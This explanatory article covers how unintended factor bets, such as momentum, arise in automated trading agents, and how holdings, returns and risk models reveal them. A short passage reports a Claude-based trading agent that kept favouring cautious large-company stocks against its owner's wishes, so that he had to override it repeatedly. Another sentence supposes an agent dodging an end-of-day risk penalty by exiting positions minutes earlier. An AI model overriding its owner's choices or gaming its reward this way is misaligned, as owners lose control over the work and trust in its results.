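# Detecting unintended risk exposures in automated trading systems

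## What an unintended exposure is and how it arises

An automated trading system is a program that decides what to buy and sell, and when, without a person approving each trade. Some of these programs follow fixed rules. Others follow a policy, which is a rule (often a neural network) that training has fitted to past or simulated markets. Recently, some owners have also begun to use language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make the decisions. All of these programs are commonly called agents. An unintended exposure is a bet that an agent makes but its designers did not want, such as a bet on one kind of share or on the direction of the whole market. Such bets are hard to detect largely because they can make money for years, and few people investigate profits.

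Opinions differ on how much trading will shift to language-model agents. Neil McDonald, US chief executive of the broker Moomoo, estimates in the Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute about 20% of his firm's volume by the end of 2026 (his firm sells the service). The professionals in St. Clair's (2026) *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expect to keep their jobs for a while yet.

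### A $100 million example

Suppose an agent has $100 million of capital. It holds $100 million of shares long, meaning that it owns them and gains when they rise. It holds another $100 million short, meaning that it has borrowed and sold them, must buy them back later, and gains when they fall. Its designers want it to profit only by choosing better companies for the long side than for the short side. Over some months, though, the long side has filled with shares that rose over the past year, and the short side with shares that fell.

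The portfolio's return is its profit divided by its capital, so a gain of $1 million on $100 million is 1%, or 100 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent, here $10,000). Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, usually stated per year. At a volatility of 5%, the year's profit would be within $5 million of its average in about two years out of three.

A factor is a source of return that many securities share. The market as a whole is one; company size is another. The one that matters here is momentum, which holds recent winners against recent losers. The version that academics mostly use has an exact recipe, in the Tuck School of Business' *Detail for Daily Momentum Factor (Mom)*. It splits American shares into small and big at the median size on the New York Stock Exchange, then into three groups by their return over roughly the past year, leaving out the latest month.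 "High" lies above the exchange's 70th percentile and "Low" below its 30th. Then:

> Mom = ½ (Small High + Big High) − ½ (Small Low + Big Low)

Exposure is how much the portfolio gains or loses when a factor moves by one unit. Suppose the drift has left our agent with a momentum exposure of 0.3. If the factor falls 10% in a month, that exposure costs the portfolio 3%, or $3 million, however good the companies are.

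Analysts who see only the returns estimate exposures by regression, fitting

> return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × momentum + remainder

The b's are betas ("beta" alone means the one on the market). Alpha is the average return left after subtracting the part due to the factors. Suppose the portfolio earned 8% last year, its market beta was zero, its momentum beta was 0.3, and momentum returned 20%. Momentum then accounts for 0.3 × 20% = 6%, and alpha is 2%. Designers who looked only at the 8% return would credit their agent's stock-picking with four times what it earned. *Measuring Factor Exposures* (2017), a practitioners' guide from the asset manager AQR, warns that without the right model, investors may mistake factor rewards for alpha.

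Even the 2% is shaky. Cochrane, in *Week 5 Empirical methods notes*, explains a standard error as the answer to a question: how much would the estimate vary if one drew new data? If the remainder has a volatility of 5% a year, one year's alpha has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, here 0.4, and researchers usually want about 2 before they take a number seriously. At this rate that would take 25 years. The momentum beta is far easier to pin down. With a factor volatility of 15%, twelve monthly returns give it a standard error of about 0.1 and a t-statistic of 3, so the bet becomes visible long before the skill does. (Among language-model traders, none of the 91 runs in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) had a significant alpha; the largest t-statistic was 1.79.)

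### Unintended by whose statement?

The momentum bet is a fault, an unintended exposure, only if it conflicts with the designers' stated intent. In a fund marketed as a momentum fund, the designers would want an exposure of 0.3 or more. Designers therefore have to state their intent precisely enough that a portfolio can fail to meet it.

A vague description of a strategy can lead to a lawsuit. Weyerhaeuser sued its manager Geewax Terker over whether the manager had followed a market-neutral strategy, and Geewax Terker settled for $8 million, almost as much as Weyerhaeuser had given it to manage. Patton (2009), in *Are “Market Neutral” Hedge Funds Really Market Neutral?*, describes the case and tests 171 funds that called themselves market neutral. Using returns from 1993 to 2003, Patton found that 28.1% of the funds had a significant correlation with the market, compared with about 5% expected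 by chance.

Some of that gap may come from the word "neutral" itself. Patton points out that equal dollars long and short are easy to verify but do not guarantee that the two sides offset each other. If our agent's long shares had moved 1.2% for each 1% move in the market and its short shares 0.9%, the portfolio would have behaved as if it held $30 million of the market outright, even though its net position was zero dollars. HFR, a hedge fund data provider, puts the typical net market exposure of equity market neutral funds at no more than 10% long or short, and Aurum (2025), an investment firm, gives the same range. That portfolio would be within the range if exposure were measured in dollars, but at three times the limit if it were measured in beta.

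A usable statement for the example might read as follows; the figures are illustrative.

| Element | For the $100 million agent |
|---|---|
| Allowed factors | None. Profit should come from specific return, the part of a share's return that no factor in the model explains |
| Tolerance bands | Market beta between −0.10 and 0.10, and the same band for momentum, size and value |
| Holding period | One to three months for a typical position |
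| Worst tolerable loss | $5 million in any month |

The bands are needed because every real portfolio has some exposure to every factor, so none could meet a flat rule of "no momentum". The holding period sets the horizon over which a reviewer should judge the bets. An agent that turns over its holdings every hour is running a different strategy, even if its average exposures look right. The loss limit covers bets that don't show up in betas. A portfolio that sells insurance against crashes can earn a small, steady income and show almost no beta for years, then lose all of that income in a week.

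Supervisors already ask for part of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, expects a firm to document each algorithm's strategy, the scope of its approval, its restrictions and its owner. But the minimum controls in PRA (2018) cover things like order size, position size and message rate. Our agent could satisfy all of these while gradually shifting its holdings toward assets that had recently risen in price.

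### Four tasks and the bet foreign to each

What counts as foreign depends on the job.

An execution agent receives an order from a client, such as "sell 500,000 shares by the close", and chooses how to split it into smaller trades. Until it finishes, the unsold shares expose the client to price moves, and no schedule avoids that entirely. The unintended exposure is a bet on price direction that the client didn't ask for, such as when the agent sells slowly because its policy predicts a higher price that afternoon.

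Market makers quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and they earn the difference, called the spread. Between buying and selling, they inevitably hold some inventory. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) divides their profit into spread profit and speculation on inventory. Profit from speculation falls outside the intended strategy, at least when the agent builds up inventory because it expects the price to move.

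Hedging is the hardest case to judge. Suppose a bank has sold an option, a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and an agent trades the share so that its gains offset the bank's losses on the option. The textbook method is delta hedging, which means holding a number of shares equal to the change in the option's value, in dollars, when the share price moves by one dollar. A learned hedge will differ from this, perhaps because it is better or perhaps because the agent has added a gamble. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) proposes subtracting the delta hedge from the learned one and treating the remainder as a separate trading strategy. If the remainder earns money on average while the agent's risk measure registers no risk in it, the agent is speculating. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025)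 similarly defines speculation as profit-seeking trades that exploit the blind spots of the risk measure. For example, a measure that averages only the worst 5% of outcomes ignores the other 95%. The paper found no such speculation in its own agents.

When an agent chooses a portfolio, exposure to any factor outside its mandate is unintended, and there are many such factors. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), which presents a learning agent for market-neutral portfolios, therefore tests the agent's returns against size, value, profitability, momentum and short-term reversal as well as the market.

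### Where the bets come from

Some unintended exposures come from plain coding errors. Suppose our agent ranks companies by profit per dollar of share price, but a bug feeds it prices from six months ago. A share that has doubled since then looks half as expensive as it is, and one that has halved looks twice as expensive. The agent therefore buys shares that have risen and shorts those that have fallen. No error message appears, and the designers still believe it is picking value stocks.

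With learning agents the code can be flawless and the objective wrong. The natural reward for a trading agent is profit, and *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows what that does to a market maker by splitting the reward into its parts:

> reward = spread earned on sales + spread earned on purchases + inventory × price change

An agent that earns a two-cent spread on 1,000 shares makes $20. If it is also holding 10,000 shares when the price rises five cents, it makes another $500. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so the agent learns to follow trends. The paper's remedy is to scale down the inventory term, so that speculation earns less reward relative to the spread. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019), the agent learned to hold positive inventory when the simulated price drifted up and negative inventory when it drifted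 down, which was sensible under its reward. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that rewards which ignore inventory can also produce ineffective and unstable agents, so the designer may not even get the profit. Our portfolio agent has the same problem if its reward is total return, since a dollar from momentum counts as much as a dollar from choosing companies.

An agent can also pick up a correlation that its designers never noticed. Companies with improving businesses tend to have rising share prices, so a search for good companies also selects for momentum. Human stock pickers do this too. Acadian's *Factor Investing* observes that long-short managers take on momentum exposure, "often unwittingly", by buying past winners with high betas (Acadian is an asset manager and sells the systematic alternative). In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), a language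 model that searched the web for stocks to buy and avoid favoured growth companies. Its exposure to the value factor, which buys shares that are cheap relative to their accounting value and shorts expensive ones, ranged from −0.52 to −1.17. The paper considers whether the results reflect skill or a learned preference for growth in a period that happened to reward it, and concludes that the tilts do not account for the performance. Not all language models favour growth. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), seven of nine leaned towards shares with high accounting value relative to their price.

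A trading agent can learn a tilt that is more cautious than its owner wants. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who taught a Claude-based agent his own trading habits and gave it $100,000 of pretend money. The agent kept favoring large, stable companies, and he repeatedly had to override it. The article attributes this to the prudent financial advice in the model's training text. That is plausible, but it doesn't test this explanation.

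Retraining can give an agent an unintended exposure it didn't have at first. Suppose the designers refit our agent every month on the latest two years of data. While winners keep winning, each refit puts a little more weight on whatever is associated with past gains, and momentum exposure rises from 0.05 to 0.08 to 0.12 without any single step looking alarming. The PRA wants firms to treat any variation of an algorithm as a new one, with its own tests, and warns them against splitting a big change into small ones that get a lighter review. Monthly retraining splits changes this way by default. Exposure can drift even when the policy doesn't change, because a share that the agent bought because of the company's accounts becomes a recent winner when its price rises.

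The last cause is crowding, which lies outside the agent. When many firms hold the same positions, one firm's forced sale pushes down the price of shares the others own. They sell in turn, and returns that looked specific to each company start to move together. In July 2026 CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that systematic funds' gains for the year had shrunk from 14.4% to 10.8% in under three weeks, on bets against some of the most crowded markets. The Hindustan Times' *The Sudden Unraveling of Wall Street’s Momentum Trade* cites Bank of America figures that rank that July as the second-worst month for momentum in around 40 years. On August 19 systematic long-short managers had their worst day in more than two years, and Goldman traced about half of the losses to momentum. Funds that had drifted into winners by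 accident lost money along with those that had chosen them. Crowded technology positions hurt hedge funds again in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). If thousands of private investors run agents on the same few language models, shared tilts could add to the crowding, though this is still conjecture.

### Four records that can reveal a bet

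Holdings are the most direct evidence of an exposure. A list of the portfolio's positions at a given moment, combined with each share's exposures, gives the portfolio's exposure at that moment. In our example, the list would show winners on one side and losers on the other. It would not show anything the agent bought and sold between two snapshots.

Returns record the profit or loss of each day or month. An outsider can use them to estimate an agent's exposures without seeing its positions. But the estimate is an average over the period, so an agent that moved from no momentum exposure to a high one will appear to have held a moderate one throughout.

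Fills are the executed pieces of each order, recorded with their time, quantity and price. Comparing them with the price at the moment of decision shows what the trading cost and whether the agent hurried or waited in a pattern that amounts to a price forecast. If an execution agent were making an unintended bet, it would show up first in the fills.

Someone has to run controlled tests to get records of how an agent responds to them. A tester might show our agent two companies with identical accounts and current prices, one whose shares rose to that price over the year and one whose shares fell to it. An agent that chooses only on the merits of the company should treat them alike. If it buys the first and shorts the second, the designers have found the momentum bet. They can run this test before the agent starts trading.

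## Measuring exposures from holdings

To turn a list of positions into a list of exposures, an analyst needs a risk model, a statistical description of what makes shares move together. The best-known models are named after Barra, a firm that Barr Rosenberg founded in 1975. (His later firm, AXA Rosenberg, became known for an error in its own risk model.) According to Barra's *United States Equity Version 3 (E3) Risk Model Handbook* (1998), the firm had about 1,200 client institutions by 1997, which together managed over $7 trillion. The index company MSCI now owns the Barra models, and its *Equity Factor Models* lists over 70 of them, covering more than 90,000 securities.

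Factor models exist because measuring how every pair of shares moves together doesn't work directly. For 2,000 shares, it would take more than two million separate numbers, most of them noise. Menchero, Orr and Wang (2011), in *The Barra US Equity Model (USE4)*, point out that a model with 60 factors needs fewer than two thousand.

### From characteristics to risk

The model starts from each share's characteristics, such as its past return, the size of the company and its accounting value relative to its price. These come in different units, so the analyst standardises them by subtracting the average across shares and dividing by the standard deviation. A share whose past return is one standard deviation above average then has a momentum exposure of +1. Menchero and colleagues weight the average by company size, so that a fund holding the whole market has an exposure of about zero to each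 of these factors. They also trim values beyond three standard deviations so that a few extreme values don't distort the rest. Industry exposures are fractions, which lets their model treat Deere, the tractor maker, as mostly a farm machinery company and partly a finance company.

Next the analyst takes a single day and regresses that day's returns, across all shares at once, on the exposures from the evening before:

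> rₙ = Σₖ Xₙₖ fₖ + uₙ

Here rₙ is the return of share n, Xₙₖ is its exposure to factor k, fₖ is the factor's return that day and uₙ is the share's specific return. The exposures are already known, and the regression solves for the factor returns. (Regression on a fund's past returns takes the factor returns as known and solves for the exposures.) If the factor return for momentum is −0.5%, a share with a momentum exposure of +1 returned 0.5 percentage points less that day than an average-momentum share that was otherwise alike. Running the regression every day builds a history of returns for each factor.

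A portfolio's exposure is the weighted sum of its shares' exposures, where wₙ is the position in share n as a fraction of capital, negative for shorts:

> Eₖ = Σₙ wₙ Xₙₖ

To get from exposures to risk, the analyst needs the factor covariance matrix F, a table of how much each factor varies and how much each pair varies together. It comes from the history of factor returns, with recent days counting for more. In Barra's short-horizon version the weight on a day halves every 84 trading days for volatilities and every 504 for correlations. If sₙ is the volatility of share n's specific return, the portfolio's variance (its volatility squared) is

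> σ² = Σₖ Σₗ Eₖ Fₖₗ Eₗ + Σₙ wₙ² sₙ²

and the share of variance due to factor k is

> shareₖ = Eₖ Σₗ Fₖₗ Eₗ ÷ σ²

The last term of the variance formula adds up the specific risks one share at a time, which is correct only if specific returns are uncorrelated with one another and with the factors. Several of the method's failures arise when this assumption is false.

### The momentum bet in numbers

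Suppose our $100 million agent holds 100 longs and 100 shorts of $1 million each. The stocks it holds long have an average momentum exposure of +0.6, and the stocks it shorts average −0.5. Shorting stocks with negative momentum exposure adds to the portfolio's own exposure, so the total is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

Say the momentum factor has a volatility of 4% a year per unit of exposure, the market's volatility is 16%, and the portfolio's market beta is 0.02. Each share has a specific volatility of 21%, which over 200 positions of 1% comes to 0.01 × 21% × √200, or about 3%. Ignoring correlations between factors:

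| Source | Exposure | Volatility per unit | Volatility from this source | Variance (in squared %) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1.1 | 4% | 4.4% | 19.4 | 68% |
| Market | 0.02 | 16% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Specific | | | 3.0% | 9.0 | 32% |
| Total | | | 5.3% | 28.5 | 100% |

The designers wanted all of the risk to be specific, but about two-thirds of it comes from momentum. Without the momentum exposure, the portfolio's volatility would be 3.0%.

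The 1.1 and the same agent's momentum beta of 0.3 against the academic factor are in different units, but they imply nearly the same volatility. The academic factor has a volatility of about 15%, so a beta of 0.3 contributes 4.5%, compared with 1.1 × 4% = 4.4%. Anyone comparing exposures from two reports should convert them to volatility first.

The 68% depends on the assumed momentum volatility of 4%. MSCI (2009) describes Barra's global momentum factor as considerably less volatile than the market, which is consistent with that assumption. But Menchero (2016), in *Factor Misalignment and Portfolio Construction*, built the lowest-risk American portfolio with a momentum exposure of one, and its volatility was 6.26% a year between the end of 1998 and the end of 2013, a period that includes two crashes. With that figure, our agent's total volatility would be 7.5%, and momentum would account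 for 84% of the variance. Momentum dominates in both cases, but the forecast of total risk changes a lot.

### Splitting one day's profit

The same ingredients explain profits after the fact. Last night's exposures times today's factor returns give each factor's part, and last night's weights times today's specific returns give the rest:

> today's return = Σₖ Eₖ (last night) × fₖ (today) + Σₙ wₙ (last night) × uₙ (today)

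Suppose that on one day momentum returns −0.5%, the market returns +1% and the specific part of the return is +0.1%. Our agent loses $550,000 on momentum, makes $20,000 on the market and makes $100,000 on its choice of companies. It loses $430,000 overall, even though its picks did well. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, apply this daily split to language-model agents.

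The designers can sum the split over months to track where the money came from. They can also see when an exposure changed, whereas a single regression over the year would average out the change.

### Setting alert bands

The designers limited momentum exposure to ±0.10 in the academic units. That limit allows momentum to contribute 1.5% a year of volatility, which corresponds to an exposure of about ±0.37 in standardised units. Our agent's standardised exposure is 1.1, about three times the limit.

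A single limit catches slow drift late. When monthly refits raised the agent's momentum beta from 0.05 to 0.08 to 0.12, the standardised exposure rose from 0.19 to 0.30 to 0.45, so only the third refit would have exceeded the limit. A lower warning threshold can catch drift earlier. One way to set it is to run the approved version of the agent on past data and measure the standard deviation of its exposure. If that is 0.12, a threshold of twice that, 0.24, would have caught the second refit.

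A two-standard-deviation line produces false alarms. An exposure that is normally distributed around zero crosses it about one day in twenty, so a reviewer who watches 20 factors would get about one false alarm a day. Requiring an exposure to persist before raising an alarm is a sensible filter. Quantopian, a now-closed platform on which amateurs wrote trading algorithms for outside capital, used a risk model to look for unwanted exposures. In the discussion under Quantopian's *New Tool For Quants*, a staff member wrote that a brief energy exposure was fine within a budget, but a consistent one was a problem. For our agent, the warning line could apply to a 20-day average and the hard limit to each evening's figure.

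Variance shares make poor alarms by themselves. If the agent doubled every position, its risk would double but momentum's share would still be 68%. Limits on forecast volatility are also poor alarms, because the forecasts move with the market. Menchero and colleagues give a measure of typical daily factor moves in America, which rose from about 0.7% in 2005–2007 to nearly 1.8% during the financial crisis. Under a fixed volatility limit, an agent could therefore have held about two and a half times as much of a factor in the calm years as in the crisis. It makes more sense to use exposure bands to detect drift and volatility limits to contain losses.

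### Stress scenarios

Volatility describes ordinary months, and at 5.3% a year it implies a standard deviation of about 1.5% for monthly returns. If returns were normally distributed, a monthly loss of $5 million, the most the designers would tolerate, would occur about once in 140 years. That figure is unreliable because, as Menchero and colleagues acknowledge, real factor returns are not normally distributed and their risk changes over time.

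A stress scenario leaves probability out and multiplies today's exposures by an assumed set of factor moves:

> scenario return = Σₖ Eₖ × assumed return of factor k

Our agent would lose $5 million if the standardised momentum factor fell 4.5% within a month (about 17% in the academic version), even if nothing else went wrong. A reviewer can also apply the factor returns from a bad past episode to the current portfolio. July 2026 would be an obvious choice because it was among the worst months for momentum in decades. The calculation needs only current holdings, so it works for an agent that started trading last week.

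### Correlated factors

The table above ignored correlations, which did little harm because the market beta was only 0.02, but in other cases ignoring them can be a serious mistake. Suppose the agent also had an exposure to a second factor that contributed 3% volatility by itself and had a correlation of −0.6 with momentum. The two bets would partly cancel, total volatility would be about 4.6%, and the second factor's share of the variance would be 5%, so a reviewer would probably ignore it. If the correlation then flipped to +0.6, total volatility would rise to 7.3% even if the agent made no trades.

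Barra's US model contains a pair of factors of this kind. Every share has an exposure of one to the country factor, in effect the whole market, and a separate beta factor captures which shares move more than the market. Menchero puts the correlation between the two factors' returns at around 0.90. Any portfolio with equal dollars long and short has a country exposure of zero, including the version of our agent whose longs moved 1.2% for each 1% move in the market and whose shorts moved 0.9%. Its market bet would appear only on the beta line, so a reviewer has to read the country and beta exposures together, as Menchero and colleagues advise.

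When factors overlap, the split of profit between them also depends on how the analyst built the model. Quantopian's model regressed each share's return on its sector's return first and used the remainder to estimate the style factors, so it attributed any return that technology shares and momentum had in common to technology. A high variance inflation factor is a warning sign of overlap. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the fraction of the variation in one factor's exposures that the other factors explain. If the others explain 80% of the variation in momentum exposures, the variance inflation factor is 5, and the estimate of momentum's separate return for that day is much less certain. It is then safer to report the overlapping factors as one group, and to rerun the risk forecast with their correlations set to zero and again with the signs of those correlations reversed.

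### Factors the model lacks

In a risk model, specific risk is the risk that the factors don't explain. If a factor is missing, bets on it show up as specific risk, which is the kind our designers want to see. Menchero and colleagues call this a common pitfall and warn that the hidden risk will falsely look diversified.

Even a slight correlation between specific returns can add substantially to a portfolio's risk. Suppose the specific returns of the agent's 200 positions have an average correlation of 0.01, counting a short position's return as positive when the share price falls. No one would notice this by looking at pairs of shares, but across all 19,900 pairs it raises the specific volatility from 3% to 5.1%.

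A risk model may lack factors for crowding or new industries. *Risk Modelling in Optimized Factor Portfolios* (2026), from SEI, an asset manager that builds its own risk models, notes that today's models include an Internet industry factor. Tests on 1999 data therefore overstate how well these models would have performed, because nobody had that factor at the time.

A risk model may leave out fast-moving factors by design. Menchero and colleagues consider a factor too unstable to include if its exposures have a month-to-month correlation below 0.80. A factor based on last week's returns would fall well below that threshold. Excluding it is reasonable in a model of monthly risk, but an agent that holds shares for three days could depend on such a factor for its returns. Quantopian's model did include short-term reversal, the tendency of recent losers to bounce back.

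The simplest check of the forecasts is to divide each day's specific profit by its forecast volatility and take the standard deviation of the results. This bias statistic should be about 1. If the forecasts are accurate, it will fall within roughly 1 ± √(2/T) in 95% of cases, where T is the number of periods. After 60 trading days the range is 0.82 to 1.18. Our agent, with a true specific volatility of 5.1% against a forecast of 3%, would score about 1.7 and clearly fail the check within a quarter.

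An analyst can look for the missing factor by running a principal component analysis on the specific returns, which finds the combinations of shares that moved together most. SEI uses a statistical model of this kind, which derives its factors from returns alone, alongside its ordinary one. In its simulation of a momentum strategy, the ratio of realised to forecast risk was much closer to 1 with the statistical model. But the statistical factors have no names, so someone has to work out what the shares with the most positive and most negative exposures to each factor have in common. Principal components also appear in pure noise, so the analyst can shuffle each share's returns across dates separately and rerun the analysis to see how strong a component must be to stand out from noise.

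### Options and trades within the day

The exposures in a standard model are linear, so a market move twice as large produces twice the loss, but options don't behave this way. Suppose our agent sells options on $50 million worth of the index that pay the buyer if the market falls by more than 10%. At first their value changes by about 10 cents for each dollar's move in the index, so they add $5 million of market exposure, or a beta of 0.05, which is well inside the band. If the index has fallen 20% when the options expire, the agent owes $5 million (10% of $50 million), less what it received for selling them. The loss calculated from the beta would be only $1 million. Stress scenarios can catch this if they recalculate the price of every option at the new market level instead of multiplying the market move by the exposure.

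Holdings snapshots miss trades that open and close between them, but the agent's account includes the profits and losses from those trades. Suppose the account showed a loss of $900,000 on the day when attribution gave a loss of $430,000. The other $470,000 must come from trading after the previous night's snapshot, including trading costs. A reviewer who records this gap every day can see whether it is large and whether it rises and falls with the market or with momentum. To measure the exposures between snapshots, the reviewer has to rebuild the positions from the fills, say every five minutes. Snapshots at random times also help, because an agent whose training penalised only the positions it held at the close could have avoided the penalty by exiting them five minutes earlier.

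### The factor alignment problem

So far, the agent's bets have fallen into the risk model's gaps by accident, but an optimiser can put them there systematically. Many trading systems choose positions by maximising expected return minus a penalty for forecast risk. If the risk model doesn't measure one part of the expected return, that part carries no penalty, and the optimiser takes more exposure to it. Practitioners call this the factor alignment problem.

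Menchero repeats an example from Lee and Stefek (2008). A manager forecasts returns using momentum over the twelve months before the latest month, while the risk model measures momentum over the latest twelve months. The two periods overlap for eleven months. A share that rose thirteen months ago gets a higher expected return and no extra risk, so the optimiser buys a lot of it. A share that rose last month gets extra risk and no extra expected return, so the optimiser underweights it. The manager ends up with two unintended bets because the definitions of momentum differ.

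The distortion can be large. In a simulation by Menchero, a portfolio built on one factor had a volatility of 2.86% when the factor carried shared risk and 0.76% when it carried none. If the true volatility is 2.86% but an optimiser that penalises variance uses 0.76%, the penalty it applies is about fourteen times too small.

Saxena and Stubbs (2015), in *Augmented Risk Models to Mitigate Factor Alignment Problems*, tested this on a simple strategy that combined value and momentum in American shares from 1999 to 2009. The optimiser held forecast active risk, the volatility of the portfolio's return relative to its index, at 3.0%, but realised active risk was 3.81%. The bias statistic was 1.27, outside the range of 0.87 to 1.13 expected if the forecasts were unbiased. In earlier work, they found that the same kind of risk model was unbiased for random portfolios. So the usual way of validating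 a risk model, on portfolios not optimised with it, can miss the problem completely.

To look for the missing risk directly, they then regressed the strategy's return forecasts, across shares, on the risk model's exposures and kept the leftover, which the model treats as purely specific. They added this leftover to the regression of returns as an extra factor. If it were purely specific, its return would have been significant at the 90% level in about 10% of months. It was significant in 40%, more often than the typical factor in the model (20–30%). Their remedy is to add the leftover to the risk model as a factor with its own volatility, so that the optimiser penalises exposure to it.

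Portfolio constraints can have the same effect as the forecasts. Handley (2014), in *Constraints in Quantitative Strategies*, summarises research in which standard constraints led to realised active risk 1.3 to 1.4 times the predicted level, because they pushed the portfolio into shared risks that the risk model left out. Saxena and Stubbs, in *The alpha alignment factor*, likewise attribute the problem to the interaction of forecasts, constraints and risk model, and don't think the risk model alone is necessarily at fault.

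Even with no factor missing, optimised portfolios tend to be riskier than forecast. Estimates contain errors, and an optimiser that looks for low risk will favour combinations whose risk the model happens to underestimate. Menchero and colleagues built 100 optimised portfolios from random return forecasts, using only factors inside their model, and all 100 were significantly riskier than predicted. They cite a formula by Shepard:

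> true volatility ≈ forecast volatility ÷ (1 − K/T)

With K = 60 factors and T = 500 effective observations, true volatility is about 14% above the forecast. Their 2011 model includes a correction for this underestimate. At full strength, the correction removed essentially all of the bias in the same 100 portfolios.

Menchero is fairly sceptical that misalignment matters much in practice. For each of twelve Barra factors, he built the lowest-risk portfolio with an exposure of one to the factor, then did the same with that factor's volatility set to zero in the risk model. Leaving the factor out raised realised volatility by 91% for beta and by an average of 11% for the other factors, with a 3% increase for momentum. When he banned short positions, the average was only 4%. Adding a factor that carried no shared risk also did harm, because the optimiser then hedged against correlations that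 were noise. MSCI's *Alpha-Risk Factor Misalignment* found that correcting for misalignment improved risk-adjusted returns in just over half of the cases it examined, by a small amount on average. *Forecast Bias Risk in Optimized Portfolios* concludes that for many active portfolios the bias in factor-model forecasts is smaller than people had thought.

These results mainly concern building portfolios, while our designers need to detect unintended exposures. Menchero's 11% is the increase in the portfolio's risk, and he doesn't report how far the faulty model's forecast was from the truth. In his momentum test, the portfolio was supposed to hold momentum, so leaving the factor out mainly spoiled the hedging. If an agent shouldn't hold momentum, a report that omits the factor would miss the exposure it is meant to detect. His warning about spurious factors also applies mainly to building portfolios.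 A reviewer can add a doubtful factor to a monitoring report without letting any optimiser hedge against it, and the worst result is a false alarm.

All of this research concerns conventional optimisers. A learning agent whose reward includes a penalty from a risk model has the same incentive, so one would expect similar behaviour, though none of these papers tests it. Such an agent may have no explicit return forecast to examine, but its holdings can stand in for one. An analyst can regress position sizes across shares on the risk model's exposures, then test whether shares with large residuals move together.

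The other check is to measure the same portfolio with a second risk model. SEI did this for a value portfolio that it had optimised with a commercial model at the end of 2019:

| | Commercial model | SEI's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Active risk | 1.25% | 1.77% |
| From factors | 0.84% | 1.53% |
| Specific | 0.92% | 0.89% |
| Factor share of variance | 45% | 75% |

The specific risk barely changed, so nearly all of the extra risk came from factors that the commercial model had not measured. Optimising again with SEI's own model reduced active risk to 1.39%, as measured by that model. A reduction is expected when the same model is used both to optimise a portfolio and to measure its risk, and SEI has a commercial interest in the result because it markets strategies built this way. SEI's simulation over 1996–2023 is a better test because it reports realised active risk, which fell from 4.2%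 to 3.7% after the switch, with about the same return.

Two models can also disagree for harmless reasons. MSCI explains that an industry factor in Barra's older US model was a fully invested portfolio that included market movements, whereas the newer model separates out the market. The two models therefore divide the risk of the same technology holding differently between market and industry. Comparing total risk before comparing the split avoids needless investigation of such differences.

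The second model is useful only if the agent never trained against it. Quantopian's staff at first hesitated to publish their exact factor definitions, because users might work around a definition without reducing the real exposure. They agreed to publish after users objected that, without the definitions, they could end up betting on the difference between two versions of the same factor. With a learning agent, the designers can address both concerns by putting one risk model in the reward and reserving another, never used in training, for the reviewer.

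## Measuring exposures from returns

Often the only record available is the value of the account. An investor in a fund gets a monthly return, and a firm that rents an agent from a vendor may get a daily profit figure but no list of positions. Sharpe (1992), in *Asset Allocation*, calls methods that work from such records "external", because they need nothing from inside the fund. The basic one is the time-series regression, which extends the earlier equation for the market and momentum to any number of factors:

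> rₜ = α + Σₖ bₖ fₖₜ + eₜ

Here rₜ is the portfolio's return on day t minus the interest on cash, fₖₜ is the return of factor k that day, and eₜ is the remainder. The analyst chooses α and the betas to minimize the sum of the squared remainders. When the factors are uncorrelated, each beta is the covariance of the portfolio's return with the factor, divided by the factor's variance.

Our $100 million agent earns roughly the cash rate on its capital whatever it trades. If that rate is 4%, failing to subtract the interest would add about 4% a year to alpha.

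A tutorial that Nitishinskaya, Granizo-Mackenzie and Margenot wrote for Quantopian recommends including many factors. Extra factors invite overfitting in a model meant to predict returns, but someone looking for hidden bets would rather have a few false leads than miss a real exposure. In an example with too few factors, they took the 2014 returns of an equal mix of Microsoft, Apple, Yahoo, Facebook and Tesla, subtracted the return of an S&P 500 fund and regressed the difference on size and value. Together the two factors accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance. Because the regression had no technology factor, someone who saw only this result would conclude that the portfolio's risk was almost entirely specific to its companies.

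### Betas in weeks, alpha in decades

The standard error of a beta is approximately

> SE(b) ≈ (σₑ ÷ σ_f) ÷ √n

where σₑ is the volatility of the remainder, σ_f is the volatility of the factor and n is the number of observations. Our agent has a specific volatility of 3%, and the standardised momentum factor has a volatility of 4%. After 21 trading days, the standard error is 0.75 ÷ √21, or about 0.16. The agent's momentum beta of 1.1 is nearly seven times that, so a single month of daily returns is enough to establish the bet.

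For alpha, expressed per year, the formula has years in place of observations:

> SE(α) ≈ σₑ ÷ √(years)

If the agent's choice of companies truly earns 1.5% a year, the t-statistic takes 16 years to reach 2, because the standard error, 3% ÷ √(years), must fall to 0.75%.

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, shows that more frequent returns improve estimates of variance but not of the average return. Suppose a period of length h is divided into n equal intervals, and returns have variance σ² per unit of time. The variance of the estimated average return is σ²/h, which doesn't depend on n. The variance of the estimated σ² is about 2σ⁴/n, which shrinks as the intervals get shorter. The average doesn't benefit because the log returns over a year add up to the last log price minus the first. The prices in between cancel, so recording them doesn't improve the estimate.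 But they do show how much the portfolio moved each day and what else moved with it, which is the information needed to estimate a beta.

| Record of the agent's returns | Standard error of momentum beta | Standard error of alpha, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 21 trading days | 0.16 | 10.4% |
| One year, monthly | 0.22 | 3.0% |
| One year, daily | 0.05 | 3.0% |
| 16 years, daily | 0.01 | 0.75% |

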